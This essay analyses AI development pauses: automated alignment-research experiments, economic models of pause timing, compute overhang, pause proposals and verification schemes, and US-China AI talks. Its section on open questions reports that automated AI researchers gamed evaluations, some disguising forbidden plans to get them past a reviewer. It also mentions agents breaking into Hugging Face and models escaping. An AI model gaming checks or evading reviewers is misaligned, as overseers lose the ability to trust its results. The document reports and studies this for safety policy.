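The companies that paused in 2026 gave up development time, so it matters what they learned while they waited. The results in the previous section, such as tighter limits on internet access, mostly make it harder for a misbehaving model to escape. Supporters of a pause also hope that researchers will learn to build models that don't misbehave.

A pause can add to safety knowledge in two ways. A laboratory can speed up its safety research by moving people and compute from capability research. The pause also delays the next model, so even safety research at its usual pace gets further before that model arrives. Neither helps much if researchers have little left to learn from existing models.

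### What weak and strong models can teach

Nora Belrose argued in the 2023 debate that safety research would stagnate during a pause. Engineers rarely get a complex system right on the first try, so they build it, see how it fails and fix it. Belrose thought a pause would disrupt this process because researchers could test their ideas only on models no stronger than GPT-4, which developers could already align fairly well.

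Belrose argued that a pause would bring back the conditions that existed before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on. They developed theories, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments. In Belrose's view this achieved very little, and some of it may have done harm, because misleading ideas spread when nobody could test them.

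Alignment research before 2020 is a limited guide to what a pause would produce, because far fewer people worked on alignment then and they had no capable models. Researchers in a pause would keep the models they already had. The earlier period does suggest that theoretical work goes badly without experiments, so much of a pause would be wasted if it also restricted experiments on existing models.

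Belrose also argued that alignment and capability are almost inseparable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers that people prefer. This made language models better behaved and also far more useful. If most safety advances are like this, a strict ban on capability research would also stop safety research, and a loose ban would let capabilities keep growing through work labelled as safety research. But the overlap also has a benefit when only some developers pause, because rivals have a commercial reason to copy a safety method that improves their products.

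Amodei agrees with the sceptics about 2023 but not about the present. The models of that time couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. He compares slowing down to study their alignment with studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He writes that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". The Hugging Face attack supports at least part of this claim, because investigators could examine how real agents had cooperated in something nobody had asked them to do.

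Researchers will presumably learn more from next year's models than from this year's, so someone could use Amodei's reasoning to postpone a pause forever. One proposal in the 2023 debate was a conditional pause, which would begin when a model did well enough on tests of dangerous abilities. Researchers would then have stronger models to study, and clearer evidence of danger might persuade governments to accept a longer pause. But the models would also be more dangerous while people studied them, and the tests might miss a dangerous ability.

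### An experiment with automated researchers

Current models can also do some of the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 could correct ten known failures in small open models with roughly two to seven billion parameters. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to comply with harmful requests).

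Five copies of Claude worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it. Another copy then checked the code, the small model trained for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks. Claude never saw the test questions, and it couldn't make the small model imitate a stronger one. Chen and colleagues threw out any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

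A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that rose from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean across the benchmarks, so a method that achieved nothing on one of them scored zero overall, however well it did on the others.

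Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a benchmark Claude had never seen. The best methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and in almost every case they reduced the bad behaviour in conversations designed to provoke it.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours each. Claude's best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Running one automated researcher cost about $4 an hour, while the humans earned $150.

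As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, this wasn't a direct comparison. Claude could test and improve its ideas, while the humans couldn't revise their proposals. Claude's result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck will have raised it somewhat. On deception, Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85% of the gap and humans closed 20%, but the human figure is an average over six researchers. Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human method.

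Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, from before most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best one closed 65% of the gap using about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This experiment is closer to what a laboratory might do during a pause, when it could use a trusted model to align a stronger one. But the two models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the same automated audit guided the search and scored the results.

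### What the experiment leaves open

The study covered only failures that people had already named and could measure. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise, such as finding information that a model has learned but leaves out of its answers. There is no benchmark for measuring progress on a new or very rare failure. Even for a known failure, someone has to build several good tests first, because methods that Claude tuned to a single benchmark didn't generalise.

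An earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gave AI agents the less settled problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. It reports that the agents outperformed human researchers. This problem matters for systems that people can no longer check, though here too the experimenters could score the answers.

Chen and colleagues found that the automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheats re-ran the same model to get a luckier score, but a few disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods the study reports came from cheating. However, Chen and colleagues add that Claude wasn't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a model that tried harder to get a high score could manipulate the evaluations.

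They also didn't check whether the improvements survive the extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks that frontier models go through. The study is encouraging about correcting known faults in current models, but it isn't evidence that anyone could align a system much more capable than Opus 4.8, whose worst failures might be new, rare or deliberately hidden.

This research didn't need a pause either. When a training run takes half an hour, a company can do hundreds of them while it develops its next model. Time matters more for failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days, because studying them may take many long experiments. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability in such cases. If they are right, a pause would help most with slow experiments, though a few weeks wouldn't be long enough for many of them.

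### What a month of waiting is worth

Economic theory can at least show what the value of a pause depends on. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses the same hazard law as Gan's model of lone pauses, but without the rival. Each month of waiting adds a month of exposure to the current AI model's state hazard, but researchers gain knowledge that makes all later development safer.

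Suppose that the laboratory afterwards resumes exactly where it stopped, at the pace it would have kept anyway. The net saving from one more month of pause is then

m × A − w

where A is all the hazard still ahead, m is the fraction of it that a month of research removes, and w is the monthly hazard of the current model. If m is 0.10, A is 0.8 and w is 0.02, a month saves 0.06. The units are cumulative hazard, H, which corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of 1 − exp(−H).

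Gan's scenario again has an 18-month takeoff period and a 75% risk at full speed, so H starts at 1.386. At the beginning, the current model adds only 0.002 a month to H and research removes about 0.119, for a net reduction of 0.117. A 12-month pause lowers H to 0.511, which is a 40% risk. Gan took the 40% from a judgment by the AI Futures Project and set the productivity of safety research to match it, so the figure is an assumption rather than a finding about pauses.

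The value of waiting an extra month falls as the takeoff goes on and turns negative after 15.9 months. By then the current model is very dangerous, and little development remains that could be made safer with new knowledge. If the laboratory moves its research compute to safety, the initial saving rises to 0.255 a month and waiting is worthwhile until month 16.7. If it gives all its compute to customers, waiting stops being worthwhile at month 14.8.

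### Early and late pauses

These results favour pausing early, but Amodei's argument about what researchers can learn from models favours waiting for stronger ones. Gan tests the case for waiting by changing two assumptions. The first change assumes that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff because researchers have better models. The second assumes that knowledge goes out of date, so that only half of what researchers learn at the start still applies at the end. The next table shows how these changes affect a 12-month pause in which research compute moves to safety.

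| Productivity of research at the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
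| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting for better models helps noticeably only if early knowledge also goes out of date, and even then waiting nine months gains just three points. Whether the knowledge lasts matters much more, with a difference of about 15 points for a pause that starts at once. A laboratory planning a pause should therefore pay close attention to whether its findings will still apply to the next few generations of models. Chen and colleagues' tests on larger models are a small start, but those models were only 4.7 times the size, and all were far weaker than frontier models.

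Gan's calculations don't contradict Amodei's view of 2023. The takeoff in this scenario begins when AI already automates machine learning engineering, so even in a pause that is early by Gan's standards, researchers would be using models far stronger than GPT-4. A threefold rise in productivity is also tiny compared with the difference between experimenting on bacteria and on people. Both could be right if a pause would have been too early in 2023 but would be at about the right time near the start of the takeoff.

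### When safety research is slower than hoped

Pausing until a laboratory meets some standard, as Anthropic may be doing with its current delay, limits the danger, but nobody can know in advance how long the pause will last. Gan considers a rule that keeps each company's monthly risk below about 1.6%. If safety research is as productive as he assumes, the rule delays development by 12 months. At half that productivity the delay is 25 months, and at a quarter it is 52. All three delays are longer than recent estimates of the American lead over China.

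A laboratory that pauses for a fixed time knows when the pause will end but not how much it will reduce the risk. Even so, in a version of the scenario where research is only a quarter as productive and the risk at full speed is still 75%, an early 12-month pause with safety research lowers the risk by 20.5 percentage points.

Some safety standards are impossible to meet by some deadlines. In Gan's scenario, the final model's state hazard without any safety knowledge is about 57 times the limit. Reducing it to the limit takes ln(57), or 4.05, units of knowledge. A laboratory that used all its compute for safety would gain at most 0.24 units a month, so it would need 17 months. The 18-month takeoff and a 12-month lead give it 30 months. If research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can meet both the limit and the deadline.

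In one plan that comes fairly close to this minimum, all compute goes to safety research for a year. Development then proceeds at the original pace, and the spare compute goes to safety. The plan works if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed, but customers get nothing for 30 months. A government project might manage that, but a company that depends on its revenue couldn't.

Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe. Claude closed 85% of the gap on deception benchmarks, but we can't infer from that figure how far the chance has fallen.

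### Compute overhang

Belrose thought that compute overhang alone could make a pause harmful, because nearly all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from sudden jumps in capability that leave no time to notice and correct a problem.

Gan's analysis shows that an overhang can also reduce the risk. He assumes that researchers learn nothing during a pause while compute keeps growing. A 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff then adds 0.028 to cumulative hazard while the laboratory waits, but reduces later hazard by 0.201. With more compute, the laboratory gets through the most dangerous stages faster, which shortens the exposure to each model. The probability of catastrophe falls by nearly five percentage points without any new safety knowledge. A pause that begins after about month 12.8 raises the risk, because the model that the laboratory holds while it waits is already too dangerous.

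The disagreement is about how the speed of progress affects danger. Gan assumes that a given gain in capability carries the same risk however fast it happens. He acknowledges that a quick catch-up could add risk if rushing makes each gain more dangerous, for example because developers skip tests. He also assumes that the current model is no more dangerous a year into a pause than at the start. Belrose pointed out that cheaper compute lets an existing model try more ideas and check its own work, so its abilities can grow even if nobody retrains it.

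The size of the overhang depends on what the pause covers. Belrose expected the computing power that a dollar buys to double every 2.5 years, which is a factor of 16 over ten years but only about 1.3 over one. In Gan's figures, a laboratory's total compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year. On these figures, most of the overhang from a short pause would come from buying more chips and building more data centres. A moratorium on data centres like the one Sanders proposed would prevent much of that, though better chips and algorithms would still accumulate. Belrose thought hardware limits would be politically harder to impose than software limits because the chips have many other uses.

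The other remedy is a gradual restart, in which the laboratory limits its research compute to the amount it used before the pause. If research took half of all compute then and the total has since quadrupled, that amount is now only an eighth of the total, and the rest can go to safety or customers. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause with safety research leaves a 15% risk if the restart is gradual and 20% if research returns to its full share of compute. But if the safety research produced no knowledge, a gradual restart would lose the benefit of the extra compute and make the pause slightly harmful.

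Overhang is probably a smaller problem for the world when only some developers pause, because the others use their chips as they get them. It may be a larger problem for the developer that paused, which would have a strong reason to use every chip at once if its rivals were level or ahead, because a gradual restart would prolong its disadvantage.

### How pauses backfire

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long people alive today should want to wait. He assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have about 1,400 with it, because of better medicine. If life expectancy were all that mattered, they should accept a risk of death of up to 97% rather than never build it. When safety improves with time, some delay is often worthwhile, but usually no more than a few years. A long wait is unnecessary if safety improves very quickly.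 If it improves very slowly, the added safety doesn't justify the lives lost to disease and old age during a long wait.

These results depend on counting only people who exist now. Bostrom notes that even very long delays can be right for someone who also counts future generations, if the delays lower the risk of extinction. In his introduction to a forum copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that the paper leaves out other important factors.

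Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Researchers could then study the system they needed to make safe. Gan's scenario is a warning against stopping that late, because a very capable system is dangerous even before its developer fully deploys it, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could do more harm than good, several of which would reduce what researchers learn. Regulatory paperwork could crowd out real safety work, and an exemption for national security could push AI from civilian laboratories into military ones. A pause that came too early could look pointless and make people less willing to pause later, when it would help. Work might also move to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative countries, which is the main danger of a partial pause.

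Other considerations would count against any pause, including compute overhang, an economic slump, a strong enforcement apparatus that outlives its purpose, and a temporary pause that becomes a permanent ban. People would also live for longer with the dangers of existing AI, some of which better AI might have reduced.

Few of these risks apply to a company that stops training for three months, while nearly all of them apply to a long national pause. The company's pause needs no enforcement apparatus and is unlikely to cause a recession. The risk of discrediting later pauses seems more serious for a company, because a short pause with nothing to show for it would be easy to mock.

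### Whether rivals would use the findings

If both the paused developer and its rivals go on to build very capable AI, the pause makes the rivals' systems safer only if they use what the paused developer learned. For this case, Gan's earlier model of a leader and a follower found that the risk remaining after the leader paused alone for 12 months fell by half if the follower adopted half of the leader's safety progress. How likely rivals are to use the knowledge depends on what kind it is.

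Published methods spread most easily. Anthropic has released the system that ran its automated researchers, and Wen and colleagues published their code. The methods also work on other companies' models. Chen and colleagues tested them on models from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba, and in a separate week-long run Claude reduced all ten failures together in two larger Chinese models. Most of the methods trained the small model on its own outputs, so a rival wouldn't need access to a stronger model to use them. But Anthropic's researchers ran these tests, and the results don't show that Alibaba or anyone else has adopted the methods.

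A rival developer will probably fix a fault more readily if its customers notice it. Businesses complain when a model invents facts or obeys instructions hidden in a document, so developers have a reason to fix those failures. But customers rarely see a model seek power or conceal its uncertainty, and some like being flattered, so the commercial incentive is weakest for some of the failures that matter most in a more capable system.

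Publishing also has a disadvantage for the developer that paused. If safety and capability are as hard to separate as Belrose thinks, a good alignment method makes a rival's product better and shortens the paused developer's lead. Keeping the method secret would protect that lead but give up much of the safety benefit.

A rival can understand a costly safeguard perfectly and still decline to pay for it. A developer that is short of chips and trying to catch up has the strongest reason to skip monitoring as expensive as OpenAI's. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced the abilities they measured, so their study offers little evidence about whether rivals would adopt costly safeguards. A law, a demanding customer or a frightening accident might lead a rival to accept the expense. The paused developer could also use the time to make its safeguards cheaper. In a partial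 pause, a fairly effective safeguard that costs almost nothing may do more good than an excellent one that only its inventor will use.

Another kind of knowledge is tacit practice, the know-how that people pick up on the job and seldom write down, such as recognising which odd behaviour is a warning sign or when a test score is too good to be true. Chen and colleagues tried to record some of it by having a monitor reject any write-up that left out a detail needed to repeat the work. But they also found that researchers must adapt benchmarks to each model, and a written method doesn't convey that judgment. In one trial on sycophancy, the automated researchers closed 23.3% of the gap when they could read one another's results and 17.1% when they couldn't, although each condition was run only once.

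People take this kind of knowledge with them when they change jobs, and outside evaluators such as METR, which has worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic, may also carry it between companies. These channels connect American companies to each other far better than to Chinese laboratories. If one American company paused, its closest rivals could probably learn much of what it learned. If the whole country paused, its influence on Chinese models would depend mostly on what its researchers published and whether Chinese developers used it.

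## How many developers a pause must bind, and how compliance could be checked

A pause has to bind only the AI developers that could reach the paused frontier before the pause ends, so a longer pause needs more participants.

By the measurements given earlier, one company could stop for a few weeks without anyone else joining. For a pause of three months or more, the leading American companies would have to stop together, and for a pause of six to 13 months, China would have to stop too. Longer pauses would need few additional countries at first, because few others have the chips. According to RAND's 2025 figures, the United States and China together held 89% of the world's AI computing capacity. An agreement between these two governments could therefore cover most of the developers that matter for a pause of a year or two.

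A five-year pause is harder, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for five years, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 550, which a university or a medium-sized company could afford. Efficiency would presumably improve more slowly if the leading laboratories stopped looking for new methods. Even so, people planning a long pause can't assume that there will be as few frontier developers as there are now.

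### What the main proposals would limit

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of GovAI, a British research institute, proposed an early scheme that covered only companies. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its work and tell the others, which would pause similar work until they had suitable safeguards. They described four versions, based on public pressure, a contract between the companies, a shared auditor or a law. No such scheme was in force in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so no other company had a duty to pause.

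The AI Futures Project has worked out rules that the American government could impose on its own companies. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, offer four options, which they call tentative:

- a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including internal ones, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve customers;
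- quotas that reserve, for example, 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for everything else;
- a rule that companies may use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier for AI research;
- a ceiling on risk, such as a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month, with independent assessors judging whether each company stays below it.

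They would start with the simple options and move towards the more difficult ones, choosing either the quotas or the rule on older models. The quotas address Belrose's point that safety and capability research are hard to separate. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety quota, so they would gain little by using it to improve their products, and auditors wouldn't try to tell the two kinds of research apart. But Chinese laboratories could also read those results and learn the safety methods, along with any advances in capability that came out of the same work.

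Lifland and colleagues think the risk ceiling would be the best system if a government ran it well, though they admit that risk estimates are subjective and that a malicious or incompetent government could misuse them. In Gan's simulations, described earlier, the quotas lowered the global risk when a rival kept racing, while the rule on older models and the risk ceiling raised it. A ceiling may therefore work better in an agreement that binds China than in a rule for American companies alone.

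The Institute for Progress is more hesitant. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues would first set thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from its riskiest research into safety work or wider use of existing AI. They aren't sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh the harms. They also want any policy to avoid "systematically disadvantaging more cautious labs and countries", which is the harm that the danger claim predicts.

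Lifland and colleagues think the government could require pacing today with almost no preparation, whereas Fist and colleagues write that their own strategy would be impossible without preparation now. Both could be right, because ordering a halt is much easier than measuring whether automated research has become dangerous. Fist and colleagues' plan depends on information that mostly stays inside the companies. They point to the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026. It would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

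Amodei's September plan starts with one company and adds others. In the plan, Anthropic first admits outside evaluators, then the industry coordinates on the pace of progress, and finally governments cooperate across borders.

Two other proposals would bind China from the start. In Gan's summary of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Semafor describes the pause as lasting only a couple of years, and found that the plan read "a bit like a fairy tale" because it depends on world leaders setting aside self-interest.

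In late 2025, researchers at MIRI published the strictest proposal, a draft international agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban large training runs and research that moves towards superintelligence or makes compliance harder to verify. The ban would last until development could continue safely, with no fixed end date.

| Proposal | Whom it binds | What it limits | How it slows outsiders | How it ends |
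|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI's coordinated pausing | Frontier companies | Work related to a dangerous ability | It doesn't | When safeguards are ready |
| Domestic rules from Lifland and colleagues | American companies | Research compute, the models used in research, or risk | Leaves them less to copy and steal | Ideally, when international rules replace them |
| Thresholds from Fist and colleagues | American companies | The riskiest automated research | Policies to extend the American lead | No fixed date |
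| Amodei's three steps | Anthropic, then the industry, then other countries | The speed of progress | Chip controls | No fixed date |
| Plan A | The United States and China | Development beyond top human experts | Checks against cheating by other countries | Restart in 2040 |
| MIRI's draft agreement | A coalition led by the United States and China | Large training runs and dangerous research | Control of chips and pressure on countries that refuse to join | When development can continue safely |

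### How inspectors could check a pause

The biological weapons treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union cheated on it for about 20 years. Advocates of an AI agreement therefore make verification central to their plans. In Plan A, each country declares its compute, inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres, and all training takes place at audited sites.

One way to check compliance is to count AI chips. Each country would declare how many it has and where they are, and inspectors would compare the totals with manufacturers' records. This is easier than counting most weapons, because a handful of companies design and make nearly all the leading chips. But if a country declared a million chips and inspectors could confirm the total only to within 5%, the country could hide 50,000, enough for a large training run.

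Manufacturers already keep sales records, and the American government licenses exports of advanced chips to China. But no international register tracks chips after they are sold, and sellers can easily lose track of them, as smuggling shows. Foreign records also don't cover the chips that China makes for itself. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because they are trying to build their own. If they succeed, inspectors will need access to Chinese chip factories.

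**Auditing data centres.** A site with 100,000 chips of the H100 class, a widely used Nvidia design from 2022, draws roughly 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. It needs substations and cooling equipment that are visible in satellite images. Epoch AI already uses such images and public permits to track the largest known sites. The images can show that a data centre exists, but not what its chips are computing.

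That requires inspectors on site. The outside evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic are not accountable to any foreign government, and no one yet has the right to inspect American data centres on behalf of China, or Chinese data centres on behalf of the United States.

If training were confined to inspected sites, other data centres could go on serving customers with existing models, so inspectors would have to tell training from serving. One method is to restrict the connections between groups of chips, because training a large model requires thousands of them to exchange data very quickly. Another is to make developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, together with the data they used. Inspectors would pick a stretch of the training at random, repeat it on their own chips and see whether they got the same result.

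Researchers have tested parts of these methods, but rival governments have never relied on them. Reinforcement learning makes compliance harder to check because a model in this kind of training spends much of its time producing attempts at a task, which looks much like answering customers. Lifland and colleagues partly avoid this problem by requiring companies to use compute for outside customers, since auditors could compare a company's claims with its customer traffic.

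Inspection can also expose secrets. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector who can confirm what a training run is doing might learn how to copy it. Much of the technical work on verification therefore aims to let inspectors confirm a few facts without seeing anything else. Fist and colleagues want the government to speed up this work so that countries that distrust each other could make agreements.

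MIRI's draft bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations and requires monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. At 40% of maximum speed, the largest cluster exempt from monitoring would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could reach that limit in a month, but it would need about eight years to reach 10^26 operations, which is closer to the scale of recent frontier models.

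So in the early years, inspectors could miss quite a few small clusters without missing a breakout at the frontier. But if efficiency keeps improving at the rate Epoch AI estimated, after five years the same 1,000 chips could match today's run of 10^26 operations in 16 days. This explains why MIRI's limit is so far below the frontier and why its draft also restricts research into better algorithms.

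A ban on research is the hardest part of a pause to enforce, because an engineer can test an idea on too few chips for satellites to detect. Governments would have to rely on interviews, spies and whistleblowers. These may work, as they did with the Soviet biological weapons programme, but perhaps only after many years.

### Why agreements have a clock

A pause may also become harder to police as it goes on, which Gan summarises as "agreements have a clock". Suppose two countries stop improving their AI at the same moment, with one ahead. The gap between their models stays the same, but both continue to install chips. If the country that is behind breaks the agreement two years later, it starts from the model it had when the pause began but has far more compute, so it catches up sooner than it would have at the start.

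In his main scenario, compute doubles every six months. A follower that cheats at the start of the pause needs 12 months to reach the point where the leader stopped. If it waits a year before cheating, it needs 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, 5.7. The response window is this catch-up time minus any time the leader needs to restart. Within that window, the leader has to discover the cheating and act.

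Inspectors don't have to be certain of catching a cheat. If they would detect a breakout at an average rate of m times a month, the chance that they find it within a window of w months is

1 − exp(−m × w)

With the payoffs given earlier, a country gets 2.5 if both countries pause and 3.2 if it breaks out successfully. If inspectors catch it in time, the other country restarts and both get 1.0, the same as in a race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32%. This requires a monitoring level m of at least 0.383/w, where w is the length of the window, so halving the window doubles the monitoring needed.

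Each country also has to want the agreement. A mutual pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept monitoring that costs more than that. Gan assumes that monitoring costs 27 × m, which limits m to 0.0556. At that rate, inspectors can deter cheating only if the window is at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below this in month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but the monitoring would cost each country more than it gains from the pause.

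The date moves a long way when the assumptions change.

| Assumption | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
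| The follower relies less on diffusion (41% of its progress, down from 81%) | 2.5 |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

Shared safety research helps by making cooperation more valuable. Gan lowers the assumed risk of catastrophe during cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, which raises the payoff from a mutual pause to 2.6. Each country then has less to gain by cheating and more reason to pay for inspectors. With cheaper monitoring, the agreement doesn't fail in month 31.8. The example pause lasts 36 months, and by then a cheat would have too little time to catch up before the planned restart.

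Plan A's pause would last 60 months, far past all of these dates, so it would need some way to push them back. This isn't a prediction that the pause would fail, because Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration and had no evidence to guide some of them.

The most direct remedy is to limit the growth of compute. The time limit exists only because a cheat has more chips each month, so a freeze on new AI chips and data centres would remove it. Gan's model treats the growth of compute as given, so it doesn't include the services lost under a freeze. A partial freeze might be enough, and it would leave inspectors with fewer new sites to check.

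In some ways, the example makes an agreement look safer than it would be in practice. A 32% chance of getting caught may deter a calculating government, but one that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of success. Cutting that chance to 10% at the start of the pause would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country would pay for. The model also leaves out false alarms. If inspectors wrongly reported a breakout, a country might restart its programme and end an agreement that everyone was keeping.

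The example is too harsh in another way, because it counts a breakout as decisive as soon as the follower passes the leader's frozen model. In the same scenario, a follower that cheated from the first day while the leader waited the full 36 months would still lose the race to build the most capable AI, because the leader would have much more compute when it restarted. The short dates therefore apply only if a temporary lead is valuable, for example because a country could use it for a devastating cyberattack.

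The result also depends on how much risk the governments see. At the 80% risk in Gan's own scenario, the leader would rather stay paused than restart, so its threat to restart in response to cheating would not be credible. About six months of safety research would make a race safe enough for the threat to be credible, and the agreement could hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If a full-speed takeoff carried a risk of only 25%, the countries would gain so little from pausing that the agreement would fail almost at once.

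### Whether uncertainty makes cheating rational

Some sceptics think no inspection system could work well enough. A government can never be sure that its rival is complying, or how close a secret project is to a decisive advantage, so these sceptics expect governments to run secret projects of their own as insurance. If both sides do this, the agreement fails even though neither wanted to break it.

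The same payoffs determine how much two countries can doubt each other before cheating becomes the better choice. A country that complies while its rival cheats gets 1.0 if inspectors raise the alarm in time and 0.6 if they don't. A country that cheats alongside its rival gets 1.0. If both countries have a 12-month window and the chance of catching a breakout is the minimum of 32%, any suspicion that the rival will cheat makes cheating the better choice, so the sceptics are right about that agreement.

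With slightly better monitoring, they are wrong. If inspectors catch 40% of breakouts in time, a country does better by complying as long as it puts the chance that its rival is cheating below 43%. If they catch 50%, that threshold rises to 67%. Signing the agreement requires more confidence in the rival than complying with it does. Monitoring that catches 40% of breakouts would cost each country 1.15, and a country would accept that only if it thought the chance of cheating was below about 20%. So doubt makes an agreement more expensive and can prevent one, but it doesn't automatically make cheating rational.

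Those who cheat on a pause also face uncertainty about the technology. A secret project is limited to hidden chips, and its leaders can't know whether it will overtake anyone before inspectors find it, or whether they can control what they build. A government will still be tempted to cheat if it expects a small secret project to let it dominate the world, which is another reason beliefs about decisive advantage matter so much.

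### Whether to start at home

In Plan A, the international agreement comes before serious domestic regulation. But Lifland and colleagues think that in practice it may be good to start with American rules, partly because these would also slow China, and then extend them to other countries as early as possible. The United States could adopt its own rules without Beijing's consent. Enforcing them would also give American auditors experience in checking how companies use their compute, a skill any treaty would need.

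But a leader that halts alone uses up the lead that would leave time to respond to a breakout from a later treaty. In Gan's main example, a follower that keeps racing catches a halted leader in 12 months, and an agreement can begin only if the follower is still at least 6.9 months from catching up. If the leader halted alone for more than about five months before signing, too little time would be left to respond. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to about eight and a half months. Arms control talks often take years, so this is a serious problem for any plan to halt first and negotiate afterwards.

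These deadlines apply to a full halt and depend on the same harsh definition of a decisive breakout. If a cheat needed a 12-month lead to do real damage, even two equal countries could keep an agreement for about a year. Domestic quotas that let American research continue slowly would use up much less of the lead, so they look like a better first step than a full halt. The government could still tighten them into a full halt once China agreed to do the same.

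### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The Chinese and US governments have started to talk about AI, though not about limiting it. Their first dialogue on the subject took place in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During President Xi's state visit later that month, they agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). China calls these talks a dialogue on AI, while Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

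The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent, who leads the American side, described the agenda on 10 November. He expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. The incident channel would let each government alert the other directly. He warned against "illusions" about their differences and said they would continue to compete.

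Six days later, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that when the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Chip restrictions are one of the main tools for slowing anyone outside a pause, and the United States tightened them while asking China to cooperate, which may add to Beijing's suspicion of American motives.

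The summit's most concrete result concerns weapons. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, or which military decisions count.

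The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round was set for 27 November. The governments don't seem to have announced any outcome since.

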